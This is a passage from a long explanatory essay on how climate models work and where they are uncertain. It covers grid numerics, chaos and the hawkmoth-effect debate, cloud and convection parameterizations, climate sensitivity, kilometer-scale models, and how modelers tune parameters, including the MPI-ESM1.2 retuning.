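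Early runs of this kind broke down after a few weeks, even with time steps short enough to be stable. Phillips explained the problem in 1959. When two waves interact, they produce shorter ones, and a grid can't represent a wave shorter than two boxes. A wave 1.5 boxes long has the same values at the grid points as a wave 3 boxes long, so the program treats it as the longer one. Energy that should have passed to smaller scales then builds up in waves a few boxes long until it ruins the simulation.

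Modelers could limit this by smoothing the flow, but the smoothing also drained energy from the real waves. In 1966, the meteorologist Akio Arakawa published another solution. In a flat, frictionless flow, the air's total energy and the total of its squared spin both stay constant. Modelers can write the transport of spin as grid arithmetic in several ways, all about equally close to the equation. Arakawa averaged three of them so that both totals stayed constant on the grid too. This keeps energy from piling up in the shortest waves, so the simulation can run for as long as the modeler likes. His scheme still made errors in each box, but they could no longer accumulate in the way that had ruined earlier runs.

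Air always conserves energy, but a program does so only if the modeler chooses arithmetic with that property. Many climate models still add a small correction at each step to offset energy that the arithmetic has gained or lost. The program is thus an engineered substitute for the law. The law is far more secure than this substitute, so nobody would use a climate model to test the conservation of mass, as *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009) points out.

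The more closely the program follows the law, the more of the law's credibility it deserves. Modelers can partly check how closely it does so without climate data, by simulating flows with known exact solutions or by halving the grid spacing to see whether the answer changes. But they have no equivalent of radiation's line-by-line codes for the motion of the whole atmosphere, because its turbulent eddies can be as small as a few millimeters.

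### Why chaos limits forecasts

Even a perfect program would need a starting state, and nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in that state grow exponentially until they are as large as the usual differences in weather between one day and another. If errors doubled every two days, halving the error in the starting data would extend the useful forecast by only two days.

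A fish pond in Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, gives a simple case. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and suppose it changes each week by the rule

r(next week) = 4r(1 − r).

Starting r at 0.301 instead of 0.300 changes its value from 0.45 to 0.72 after eight weeks and from 0.04 to 0.62 after ten. An error that small in the first count makes a forecast for week ten useless.

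The statistics of the pond are still easy to predict. From almost any starting value, r spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. If colder water reduced the 4 in the rule to 3.8, r could never exceed 0.95 after the first week. You can work this out without knowing how many fish there are today. In a climate projection, added carbon dioxide is like the colder water.

The pond shows that a chaotic system can have predictable statistics, but it doesn't prove that the climate's statistics are predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard mathematics of a chaotic system's long-run behavior doesn't apply when outside conditions are changing significantly, as they are now.

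Because the starting data are uncertain, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. In 2007, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran 51 at a time. If it rains in 40 of the 51, forecasters can put the chance of rain at roughly 80 percent.

### Small errors in the equations

An ensemble protects against errors in the starting state, but every run in it uses the same equations. Frigg and colleagues argue that a small error in those equations can distort the results more than chaos can. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitivity to starting conditions.

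They gave the pond a slightly different true law:

r(next week) = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The simple rule is never wrong by more than about 0.005 in one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 possible starting values and followed them under both rules. The two sets of results still overlapped fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. By then, someone using the simple rule would have given a high probability to things that did not happen and almost none to what did. The researchers repeated the test with 2,048 different sets of starting values. The two rules' probabilities agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and the simple rule's were badly misleading in almost half.

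Even the four-week forecasts were costly to rely on. The researchers imagined casinos that each started with £1 million and took bets on the pond, using the simple rule's four-week forecasts to set their odds. The gamblers knew no more than the casinos did. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last one went bankrupt after 40.

Frigg and colleagues then argue that the pond is not a special case. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behavior only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems with several variables are not stable in this sense, and nobody has shown that climate models are. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who use such models for quantitative prediction should have to show that the models are stable. They concede that they have no rigorous proof that the probabilities will generally be wrong.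 They also say that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. Their main example of overreach is a 2009 British project that gave probabilities for details such as the temperature of London's hottest day in 2080.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated and that the comparison with the pond does not hold for many climate predictions. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, summarize one difference: the pond forecaster tries to predict a particular pond's state in week eight from its state today, whereas a climate projection is meant to give the change in averages under a given forcing, independent of today's state. The critics also find the reassurance about basic physics too easy, because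 working out how much of the warming people have caused requires comparing the real world with one without human emissions, and only a model can supply the second.

Nabergall and colleagues also object that one badly behaved equation close to the simple pond rule doesn't show that most nearby equations behave badly, or that the errors climate modelers actually make are of that kind. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state leads to a different future, and mathematicians have a standard way to define "almost every" for states. They have no equally natural way to define it for equations. Frigg and colleagues accept this difference between states and equations, and use it to argue against averaging the predictions of all possible models.

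The pond example partly supports both sides. After 16 and 32 weeks, the results from the two rules became similar again and approached the same long-run pattern, as Winsberg and Goodwin's reply would suggest. Frigg and colleagues respond that this can't be expected in general, especially for a changing climate. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith maintain that their critics' arguments fail.

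The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that any small error must ruin a projection of global temperature, but it doesn't show that the errors in climate models are harmless. An error in the equations that makes clouds reflect a little too much sunlight in a warmer world, for example, can shift the long-run averages even without chaos. Frigg and colleagues' warning is strongest for detailed local probabilities.

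### What daily forecasts test

Weather forecasting is the most demanding regular test of a dynamical core. When a weather model and a climate model share a core, forecasters test its treatment of winds, fronts and storms every day against observations made after the forecast. By Lynch's account, the useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, and American three-day forecasts became as good as 36-hour forecasts had been 15 years earlier. If the numerical substitute for the laws of motion were badly wrong, forecasters would find out within days. Ensemble forecasts also bear on the hawkmoth effect. All 51 runs at ECMWF used the same imperfect equations, yet by 2007 their probabilities had become forecasters' main guidance for the medium range. Errors in the equations therefore do not make such probabilities useless over several days.

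Forecasting is a much weaker test of slow changes. Suppose a model gains one watt too many per square meter. Even if all the extra heat stayed in the air, a ten-day forecast would be less than 0.1 °C too warm, which would be hard to notice among other errors. Over a century, the same error could warm the model by about 0.3 °C before any feedbacks. Forecasters also restart from new observations every day, which removes errors before they build up. A climate run continues for decades without correction, so a scheme that slowly loses air or energy might work well for forecasting and still be useless for climate.

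Forecasters also can't test how clouds, sea ice or the deep ocean will respond to warming that hasn't happened yet. Their success isn't specific evidence for the equations, since neural networks can now produce good forecasts without solving any of them. A good forecast in today's climate is only indirect evidence that the formulas for F, Q and S will still work in a warmer one.

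## Clouds and other processes too small for the grid

Much of the heating and moisture that a dynamical core takes from other parts of the program depends on clouds. Most clouds are far smaller than a grid box, so modelers have to parameterize them. Conservation laws limit the formulas they can use but still leave modelers many choices, and those choices are a main reason climate models disagree about future warming.

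### What averaging leaves out

Wind carries water vapor, so the exact equation for moisture contains the product of wind and humidity at every point. The program has only the average of each over a box. Let w be the upward wind and q the humidity, let angle brackets mean an average over the box, and let w′ and q′ be the local departures from those averages. Then

⟨wq⟩ = ⟨w⟩⟨q⟩ + ⟨w′q′⟩.

The program can compute ⟨w⟩⟨q⟩. The last term is the vapor that small-scale motions carry, and the box averages do not determine it.

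Suppose clouds cover 1 percent of a box. Inside them, air with 15 grams of vapor per kilogram rises at 0.99 m/s, and everywhere else air with 10 grams per kilogram sinks at 0.01 m/s. The average vertical wind is zero, so the product of the averages, ⟨w⟩⟨q⟩, is zero. But the clouds carry up more vapor than the sinking air brings down. If a cubic meter of air weighs 1 kg, the net upward flow is about 0.05 grams of vapor per square meter per second, enough for 4 mm of rain a day. A box with the same averages and no clouds might carry no vapor upward.

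Modelers can derive an equation for ⟨w′q′⟩ from the laws of motion, but it contains averages of three departures multiplied together. The equations for those averages contain averages of four, and so on without end. Eventually the modeler has to supply the missing quantity by assumption, which physicists call a closure. Conservation of water requires that vapor leaving one layer arrive in another, but it doesn't determine how much vapor moves.

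Modelers have a good closure for turbulence in roughly the lowest 100 meters of the atmosphere. Monin–Obukhov similarity theory simplifies the equations of motion so that only a few unknown functions remain. Researchers worked out these functions from measurements over a Kansas field of wheat stubble in the summer of 1968, and climate models now use them around the world. In *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*, Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024) call this a success story with relatively few exceptions, mainly where convection is strong.

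Nobody has found comparable functions for deep convection. One difficulty is that averages over clouds are much less regular than the averages behind the gas law, because a grid column holds only dozens to thousands of clouds, while a cubic centimeter of air holds more than 10¹⁹ molecules. Another is that convection occurs at every size from a small puff to a cluster of storms wider than a grid box, so no natural gap in size separates the motions the grid can represent from those too small for it.

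### Sundqvist's cloud fraction

In 1989, the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist and his colleagues published a simple formula for cloud cover:

C = 1 − √[(1 − RH) / (1 − RH_crit)].

Here C is the fraction of the box that clouds cover, RH is the box's average relative humidity, and RH_crit is the humidity at which the first cloud forms. If RH is 0.9 and RH_crit is 0.8, C is 1 − √(0.1/0.2), or about 0.29.

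The formula looks arbitrary, but Tompkins (2005), in *The parametrization of cloud cover*, derives it from an assumption about the air inside the box. If temperature and humidity were uniform, the box would be either entirely clear or entirely cloudy, so partial cloud cover requires some variation. Suppose the total amount of water varies evenly, with every value between a minimum and a maximum equally common, and suppose all vapor above the saturation limit condenses at once. The relative humidity is then exactly 1 in the cloudy part and averages 1 − (1 − C)(1 − RH_crit) in the clear part. Weighting the two parts by their areas gives

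RH = 1 − (1 − RH_crit)(1 − C)²,

and solving this for C gives Sundqvist's formula. In the example, the clear 71 percent of the box has an average relative humidity of about 0.86.

Thermodynamics determines the saturation limit, and the two parts must add up to the average for the box. The modeler chooses everything else, including the threshold, which sets how widely the humidity varies. At a humidity of 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 gives 42 percent cloud cover and a threshold of 0.85 gives 18 percent. The shape of the variation matters as much. Some modelers assume a triangular distribution, in which values near the middle are the most common. With the original threshold of 0.8, that assumption lowers cloud cover from 29 percent to about 14 percent.

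Tompkins lists nine shapes that modelers have used, and observations do not single out one of them. In three years of balloon measurements near the ground, roughly half the data had a single peak, symmetrical or skewed, and another quarter had several peaks. A fixed threshold also gives the same cloud cover at 80 percent humidity whether the box contains a thunderstorm or a flat layer of cloud along a front, though the clouds in the two cases are likely to be quite different.

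The Met Office, Britain's weather service, says in its model's documentation that nearly all cloud schemes assume excess vapor condenses at once. This assumption is reasonable for liquid droplets but poor for ice clouds, because very cold air often holds more vapor than the saturation limit for ice.

More elaborate schemes still depend on assumptions, though in different places. In 1995, ECMWF adopted a scheme that carries cloud cover forward from one time step to the next, adding and removing cloud as conditions change. It still needed a fixed humidity threshold in clear air. As a side effect, cooling a partly cloudy box and then warming it by the same amount left more cloud than before, even if no rain fell. Finer grids contain more of these small cycles of cooling and warming, so Tompkins warned that the same scheme might produce a cloudier world on a finer grid.

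### A mass-flux convection scheme

Convective clouds also carry heat and water upward, and modelers need a separate formula for this. Akio Arakawa, whose numerical method had made long simulations possible, developed an influential one with Wayne Schubert. Their paper *Interaction of a Cumulus Cloud Ensemble with the Large-Scale Environment* (1973; journal version 1974) represented the clouds in a grid column as a collection of rising plumes of different kinds.

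Each kind of plume has a mass flux M, the mass of air that rises through a square meter of the box per second. As the plume rises, it draws in air from its surroundings, a process called entrainment. If it draws in a fixed fraction λ of its own mass per kilometer, then

dM/dz = λM,

so M grows exponentially with height z. With λ at 0.1 per kilometer, 61 percent of the air in a plume 5 km above its base comes from the base. With λ at 0.5, only 8 percent does. Small clouds have large values of λ, so dry surrounding air dilutes them quickly and they stop at lower heights.

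The scheme follows the plume's energy through the quantity h = c_pT + gz + Lq, where L is the heat that each kilogram of vapor releases as it condenses. Condensation turns vapor into heat without changing h, so only mixing changes it:

dh_c/dz = λ(h_e − h_c),

where h_c is the value in the cloud and h_e the value in the surrounding air. The plume rises until it is no longer lighter than its surroundings, then spreads out. Between the clouds, air sinks to replace what has risen, and compression warms it. This sinking is the main way that convection heats the rest of the box.

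These steps conserve mass, energy and water. But no physical law requires a plume to have the same λ all the way up or to release its air only at the top. The scheme also needs a formula for how much cloud water turns to rain, and Arakawa and Schubert described the one they used as very crude.

The budgets also do not determine how much convection there is. To answer that, Arakawa and Schubert defined the cloud work function, A, which measures how much energy of motion a plume gains from buoyancy for each unit of mass flux at its base. Large-scale processes, such as radiation cooling the upper air, increase A, and convection reduces it by warming the surroundings. For a single kind of cloud,

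dA/dt = G − KM_B,

where G is the rate at which large-scale processes increase A, M_B the mass flux at the base of the clouds and K the reduction in A per unit of that flux. Arakawa and Schubert assumed that convection removes instability as fast as other processes produce it, so that dA/dt is nearly zero and M_B = G/K. Suppose large-scale cooling adds 50 joules per kilogram to A each hour, and each gram of mass flux per square meter per second removes 5. The scheme then sets the flux at 10 grams per square meter per second. With many kinds of cloud, each kind affects the others, so the program has to solve for all of them together.

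This assumption, called quasi-equilibrium, is plausible when clouds respond much faster than the large-scale weather changes. Arakawa and Schubert acknowledged that they had no prior reason to believe that large-scale conditions always determine how clouds behave. They argued that nobody could hope to calculate convection uniquely from those conditions without quasi-equilibrium, which is a good reason to want the assumption to be true but is not evidence for it.

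The observational evidence is also disputed. Mapes (1997) argued that the observations Arakawa and Schubert offered for deep clouds would fit their theory no matter how convection varied. Convection drives some of the large-scale rising air that researchers had treated as its cause, so a correlation between the two does not show that one controls the other.

Agreement among models is also not good evidence for their convection schemes. Arakawa (2004), in *The Cumulus Parameterization Problem*, observed that schemes built on very different reasoning produced comparable average climates when modelers prescribed the temperature of the sea. All the surviving schemes stabilize the air in some way, and the fixed sea temperature pulls the air above it back toward the right temperature, so both effects hide mistakes in the schemes. In a projection, the sea warms along with the air and no longer corrects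 it, just when modelers need the scheme to work in a new climate.

### How clouds affect climate sensitivity

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by absorbing infrared radiation from below. Warming can change how much of the sky they cover, how high they are and how bright they are, and even small changes matter. Suppose a layer of low cloud reflects 40 percentage points more of the incoming sunlight than the dark sea under it. If such cloud disappeared from 1 percent of the Earth's surface, the planet would absorb about 1.4 W/m² more sunlight (340 W/m² of incoming sunlight × 0.4 × 0.01). That is more than a third of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

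The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated the cloud feedback at 0.42 W/m² per degree of warming, with a 90 percent range from −0.10 to 0.94. A positive value means that changes in clouds add to the warming. The IPCC's central estimates for everything other than clouds imply that the Earth loses about 1.58 W/m² more energy for each degree it warms. With its forcing of 3.93 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide,

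climate sensitivity = 3.93 / (1.58 − cloud feedback).

The low end of the range for clouds gives 2.3 K of warming, the central value 3.4 K and the high end 6.1 K. Clouds alone could therefore make the difference between moderate and extreme warming. The IPCC gives a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4 K because it also used evidence from past climates and from the warming so far.

The models in CMIP6 had climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 K. A model can conserve energy and still have a sensitivity anywhere in this range, since conservation doesn't determine how clouds respond to warming. Because of this spread, the date when warming passes 2 °C varies by several decades between models, according to Schneider and colleagues. But Schmidt notes that much of the large-scale behavior that models project does not depend significantly on the details of the parameterizations.

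In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced the higher values in the newer models largely to low clouds outside the tropics. These clouds shrank or dimmed more as the climate warmed than they did in the previous generation of models, so the Earth absorbed more sunlight.

Ice probably explains part of this. Many clouds over the cold oceans contain both ice and supercooled droplets, which stay liquid below the freezing point. When such a cloud warms, droplets replace some of its ice. The droplets are smaller and more numerous than the ice crystals, so the cloud reflects more sunlight, which opposes the warming. A model that starts with too much ice exaggerates this effect because it has more ice to convert. Correcting the excess makes today's clouds more realistic, but it could also make the model warm more. The higher sensitivity might be correct, or the excess ice might have been offsetting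 an error elsewhere in the model.

### Models that warm too fast

Several of the most sensitive models also warmed too fast in simulations of recent decades. In earlier assessments, the IPCC generally based its projections on the average and spread of all the models. In 2021, it instead gave more weight to models that matched observed warming and combined their results with its separate estimate of climate sensitivity.

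Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2022, called this the "hot model" problem. They warned that other researchers were projecting too much warming because they still averaged all the CMIP6 models equally. They suggested using only models whose response to carbon dioxide falls within the IPCC's likely range. Alternatively, researchers could study the effects of 2 °C of warming, whenever a given model reaches it. A model that warms too fast may still be useful for this, because its rainfall pattern at 2 °C can be reasonable even if it gets there too early.

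Comparing models with past warming is a sensible check, but as models A and B showed, a wrong estimate of the effect of haze can hide a model's excessive sensitivity. The IPCC's use of evidence from past climates helps because that evidence doesn't depend on how much haze people have produced. Under this procedure, a detailed, physically based simulation can also lose its influence on the projected warming if simpler evidence contradicts its result.

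### Kilometer-scale models

One proposed remedy is to make the grid fine enough to represent storms directly. Modelers could then turn off the convection scheme and rely more on the equations of motion. Balaji (2020), in *Climbing down Charney's ladder*, reports that many scientists see no other way to correct certain old errors. The best known of these errors is a second belt of heavy tropical rain that many models have produced south of the equator, where the real ocean gets much less rain.

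Results up to 2024 were mixed. Schneider and colleagues compared four simulated years from two kilometer-scale models with observations. Both models simulated the radiation leaving the Earth better than coarser models did, but their rainfall errors were not much smaller and in some cases were larger. In another experiment, five models with grid spacings of 3.3 to 7.8 km simulated August 2020. They reproduced the heavy rain on the slopes of the Himalayas and New Guinea but still put too much rain over the tropical South Pacific and Indian Oceans.

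These tests are evidence that finer resolution alone will not fix the models. They are weaker evidence about what kilometer-scale models could eventually do, because the models took too much computing for modelers to systematically adjust the remaining cloud formulas for the finer grid. Some of those formulas had been designed for grid boxes about 100 km wide.

A finer grid also leaves out much of the motion. The shortest wave a model can represent properly is about seven grid boxes long. Schneider and colleagues extrapolated aircraft measurements to smaller scales to estimate how much of the energy in vertical motion different grids would capture. The computing requirements below assume the same number of vertical layers for every grid.

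| Grid spacing | Share of vertical energy captured | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 0.6% | 1 |
| 15 km | 7% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 km | 43% | 1,000,000 |

Making a grid ten times finer takes about a thousand times as much computation, because the grid has a hundred times as many columns and the time steps must be a tenth as long. Even a 1.5 km grid misses more than half the energy in vertical air motion. The missing motions include those from about 1 to 100 meters across that produce low clouds, which account for much of the disagreement over climate sensitivity. The droplets and ice crystals inside clouds will remain too small for any global grid.

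### Better schemes informed by data

Schneider and colleagues recommend grids of 10 to 50 km for routine use because modelers need hundreds or thousands of runs to adjust uncertain formulas and explore the range of possible climates. A single simulation at 1 km takes as much computing time as about a thousand at 10 km.

They think the cloud formulas themselves can improve. Modelers based today's convection schemes largely on descriptions of how clouds look and behave, rather than deriving them step by step from the equations of motion, as Monin and Obukhov did for air near the ground. Many models have separate schemes for shallow and deep convection, with an abrupt switch between them that doesn't exist in nature. The schemes also don't approach the original equations of fluid motion as the grid gets finer, which is a basic test they should pass.

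Schneider and colleagues propose starting from those equations, averaging them separately over the rising plumes and the air around them, and keeping the conservation laws that result. The plumes' state would also depend on their past, so convection could lag behind changes in the large-scale weather instead of balancing them instantly. Some quantities would remain unknown, such as the entrainment rate λ, which strongly affects a model's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and has proved very hard to measure. Modelers would use machine learning to estimate these quantities from observations and detailed simulations, without replacing the whole scheme with a neural network.

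Modelers hope that such quantities follow the same rules in every climate when expressed as ratios without units, as in the functions from the Kansas wheat field. A 2022 study by Ignacio Lopez-Gomez and others, including Schneider, found that formulas learned in this way worked well in simulated climates warmer than those used for training. That is encouraging, but testing the formulas against detailed simulations couldn't reveal errors that both share.

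Observations alone aren't enough to predict how clouds will respond. Carbon dioxide alters clouds directly, by changing how the air heats and cools, and indirectly, by warming the surface. Carbon dioxide and surface temperature have risen together in recent decades, so a purely statistical fit can't reliably separate their effects. Modelers need to separate these effects to predict what would happen if, for instance, people reflected sunlight away from the Earth to cool the surface while carbon dioxide stayed high.

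## Tuning: fitting uncertain parameters to observations

A climate model contains many numbers, such as the entrainment rate or the humidity at which clouds first form, that neither theory nor measurement determines precisely. Modelers tune these numbers by choosing values that make the whole model resemble the observed climate. A model tuned to match an observation may do so even if its physics is wrong.

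### How modelers tune a model

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes tuning at three levels. Modelers may adjust a single parameterization, often in one column of air. They then adjust whole components, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, using observed values for whatever the other components would supply. Last, they join the components and adjust the full model.

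Modelers usually tune a model to match Earth's energy budget at the top of the atmosphere, which is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the infrared radiation it emits. Earth currently gains roughly 0.5 W/m², which mostly warms the ocean. Modelers first run the atmosphere for several years over a sea held at its observed temperatures and compare the model's budget with the real one. They then connect the ocean and check whether the model settles near the right temperature.

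A model that conserves energy will warm or cool until its energy budget balances, whatever its parameters, but tuning determines the temperature at which this happens. A shift of 1 W/m² in the budget typically moves that temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K, so modelers aim to get the budget right to within a few tenths of a W/m². Many models save computing time by calculating radiation only at some time steps, which alone can cause an error of several W/m². Some tuning therefore compensates for shortcuts in the program rather than ignorance about the climate.

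Modelers mostly adjust the parameters that control clouds, which cool the Earth by about 20 W/m² overall. Changing that effect by 5 percent shifts the energy budget by 1 W/m², and observations can't rule out a change that small. One commonly adjusted parameter is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also emits more infrared radiation to space. Others include how fast cloud water turns to rain and how strongly rising plumes mix with the air around them. After clouds, modelers most often adjust the reflectivity of snow and sea ice, mixing in the ocean, and the drag of mountains on the wind.

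A climate model's energy budget can balance even when both of its terms are wrong. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes a version of the German climate model ICON that had gone through many changes without retuning. This version could reach a reasonable balance only by absorbing too much sunlight and emitting too much infrared radiation. The researchers corrected both errors by hand, a method they called "expensive and luck-dependent." They varied 13 parameters and used about 300 simulations, most of them ten years long.

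### Choosing targets and reporting them

Each modeling center decides what to tune for. In 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 centers, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to obtain desired properties. The energy budget at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70 percent and global surface temperature for 26 percent. A group interested in Europe's climate may care most about the heat the North Atlantic carries, while another may concentrate on tropical rain.

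Computers can search for good parameter values automatically, but people still have to decide which observations to match and how much weight to give each. An automatic search can also improve the match to those observations by making some other process unrealistic, which modelers call overtuning. History matching reduces this risk by ruling out values that give unacceptable results instead of looking for a single best set.

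Groups did not have to document their tuning for the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, the one before CMIP6. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that groups said little about it because many modelers saw tuning as tinkering rather than science, and some may have worried about helping people who reject climate projections. RealClimate (2016) disputed an article in *Science* that described the subject as a taboo. Readers need to know how a model was tuned, especially to interpret a good match with past warming. In the survey, 35 percent of centers rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive tuning target, while 30 percent would not consider it at all.

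### Flux adjustments

Early coupled models used a cruder correction. Modelers had developed the atmosphere and ocean models separately, and the heat and fresh water that one supplied at the sea surface did not match what the other required. When they joined the two, the simulated climate drifted away from the real one. To stop the drift, they added or removed fixed amounts of heat and fresh water at each point on the sea surface, a practice called flux adjustment.

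Suppose an ocean model needs 30 W/m² in some region to stay at its observed temperature, but the atmosphere model supplies only 20. The program then adds 10 W/m² there at every step. No physical process provides this heat, and nobody has reason to think 10 would still be correct in a warmer climate. In some places, the adjustments in actual climate models were several times larger than the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

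In 2001, the IPCC reported that several models kept a stable surface climate for centuries without flux adjustments. Better components had largely closed the gap between the fluxes the ocean model required and those the atmosphere model supplied, so modelers no longer had to add artificial corrections to keep the climate stable. RealClimate distinguishes flux adjustment, which is now much rarer, from choosing the best value of an uncertain parameter within reasonable bounds.

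Removing the flux adjustments did not remove every error behind them. Dommenget and Rezny (2018), in *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, argue that flux adjustments may be better than tuning. In experiments with a much simpler climate model, they found that tuning made errors in different parts of the model compensate for one another, while flux adjustments performed better in most respects. This result may not hold for full climate models. But flux adjustments are at least visible, since anyone can map them, whereas a compensating error in a cloud parameter is hard to find.

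### How MPI-ESM1.2 came to match past warming

In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that real models resembled the invented models A and B. Real models with a high climate sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing, so their simulations of past warming differed less than one would expect. A post on Judith Curry's climate blog, *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2016), asked how every model could reproduce twentieth-century warming even though their sensitivities varied by a factor of two, and whether tuning was the reason. The question is fair, but not every model reproduced that warming, and Kiehl's pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

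*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) documents exactly how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned a model to past warming. The institute's previous model had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 K and already warmed more than the real world had. In 2013, its developers corrected programming errors that affected energy conservation and cloud cover. The sensitivity then rose to about 7 K, because low clouds over the tropical oceans now disappeared quickly as the climate warmed.

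The developers did not want to put the errors back. They could have offset the extra warming with more cooling from haze, but they had no plans at the time to add such effects. So they decided to lower the model's climate sensitivity. They aimed for 3 K and discussed rejecting anything above 4 K.

A full test of sensitivity would have taken weeks or months, because the ocean has to settle before the experiment can begin. The developers instead ran the atmosphere alone for ten years over today's sea, and for another ten over a sea 4 K warmer. Dividing the change in the energy budget by 4 gave λ, the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. They then scaled the sensitivity of the old model:

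new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × λ_old / λ_new.

In the corrected version, λ was about half its old value, which gave a sensitivity of 7 K. Both runs finished overnight, so the developers could check the sensitivity after each change.

| Stage | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 3.5 K |
| After correcting the programming errors | about 7 K |
| First retuned version with an ocean | 4.8 K |
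| Final model, MPI-ESM1.2 | about 2.8 K |

The most effective change by far was to increase the entrainment rate for shallow convection, which the developers raised tenfold in their first tests. At the original rate, rising plumes mixed little with the surrounding air, so they rose high and rained out much of their water. Nearly all the low cloud therefore lay in the bottom kilometer of air. Warming strengthened the convection, which dried that layer and destroyed the cloud. With more mixing, the plumes left moisture between 1 and 3 km up, and clouds formed there too. In a warmer climate, cloud gains in this upper layer largely offset losses in the lower one.

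Other changes reduced the sensitivity but had side effects. Lowering the humidity threshold for cloud higher in the atmosphere dried the tropical continents, for reasons the developers did not understand. Keeping more ice in the clouds over cold seas made the Arctic sea ice too thin, because icy clouds reflect less sunlight. The developers reached a satisfactory compromise only after they found another control, which let low cloud form more readily beneath a layer of warm air.

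On average, the final model tracked observed warming very well, both in 100 simulations with one set of past forcings and in 10 with a newer set. Mauritsen and Roeckner then used a simple two-layer model to estimate that, if the sensitivity had been 7 K instead, the world would have warmed about 0.5 K more than it did. Increasing the peak cooling from haze from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² corrected the total warming but made the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold, so the timing of past warming provides some information that the total does not.

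Mauritsen and Roeckner say that matching past warming is necessary for trusting a model's projections, but not sufficient. They placed no separate limits on the individual feedbacks, so their model could have reached a reasonable total feedback while representing clouds incorrectly. They also suggest that other groups may have discarded very sensitive versions of their models, which would make the published models agree more than they should, but they could not establish how common this is.

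### One model with sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 K

Developers tune toward one version of a model and usually publish only that version. In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) examined the versions developers could have chosen instead. They varied six cloud and rain parameters in a British climate model, giving each two or three values that experts considered plausible. Members of the public ran the simulations on their home computers. Each simulation covered 45 years: 15 to calibrate the ocean, 15 under normal conditions and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide.

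The researchers analyzed 2,578 simulations. After removing unstable runs and averaging those that differed only in their starting states, they had 414 versions of the model. They excluded six more that cooled because of known flaws in the simplified ocean. The sensitivities of the rest ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 K. Most were near the original model's 3.4 K, but 4.2 percent exceeded 8 K. When the researchers left out every version with an altered entrainment rate, no remaining version had a sensitivity above 8 K. Entrainment was also the most important parameter in Hamburg.

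All the versions matched today's temperature, pressure, rainfall and heat exchange with the sea about as well as other leading models did. A modeler therefore can't infer from such a match whether a model's sensitivity is 3 K or 10 K.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The experiment used a form of flux adjustment, in which the program calculated the ocean heat flow each version needed to keep its sea at the right temperature, then held that flow fixed. The comparison with observations also left out radiation at the top of the atmosphere, the main target of ordinary tuning. Researchers who later compared the same atmospheric model with satellite measurements of that radiation found a considerably narrower range of plausible sensitivities. Finally, the percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on which values the experts happened to suggest.

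### Freeman Dyson's objection

The physicist Freeman Dyson objected that climate models are full of fudge factors. Modelers fit these to the existing climate, so the models agree with it, but he saw no reason why the same factors should work in an atmosphere with much more carbon dioxide.

Some of the fitted numbers could change in a warmer world. If storms clustered differently, for instance, the best entrainment rate for a 100 km box might be different too, and tuning to today's climate would not reveal it. A parameter can also cause trouble without changing, if its value is already wrong and another error hides the mistake. *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model* describes a case from the American model CM3. The modelers built two alternative versions, which reached the desired radiation balance with different combinations of cloud parameters. One of them simulated twentieth-century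 warming better than the published model, but Hourdin and colleagues explain that to get this result, the modelers had to let cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support. Someone who judged the versions only by past warming would have picked the one with less realistic clouds.

Conservation laws limit how far such errors can go. *Energetics of PCMDI/CMIP3 Climate Models* (2009) points out that if a model conserves energy and its climate is steady, its energy budget must average zero, even if it is badly tuned. So a cloud parameter can alter the warming only by altering how much sunlight the planet absorbs or how much infrared radiation it emits. Modelers also don't fit the forcing from carbon dioxide to the climate record. For a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause no warming, clouds would have to offset nearly 4 W/m² before any warming had changed them. Dyson's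 objection is therefore serious for how much the Earth warms, which depends heavily on fitted cloud formulas, but much less serious for whether it warms at all.

This protection depends on how well the program conserves energy. If a model creates or loses energy, its budget settles at a false value, which can shift as the climate changes, and nobody can then say exactly how much heat the forcing has added. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for both physical and data-driven climate models, checks for this problem by measuring the average imbalance and its drift over the last 100 years of a simulation under preindustrial conditions. Its developers acknowledge that not all models strictly conserve energy.

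### Using the same data twice

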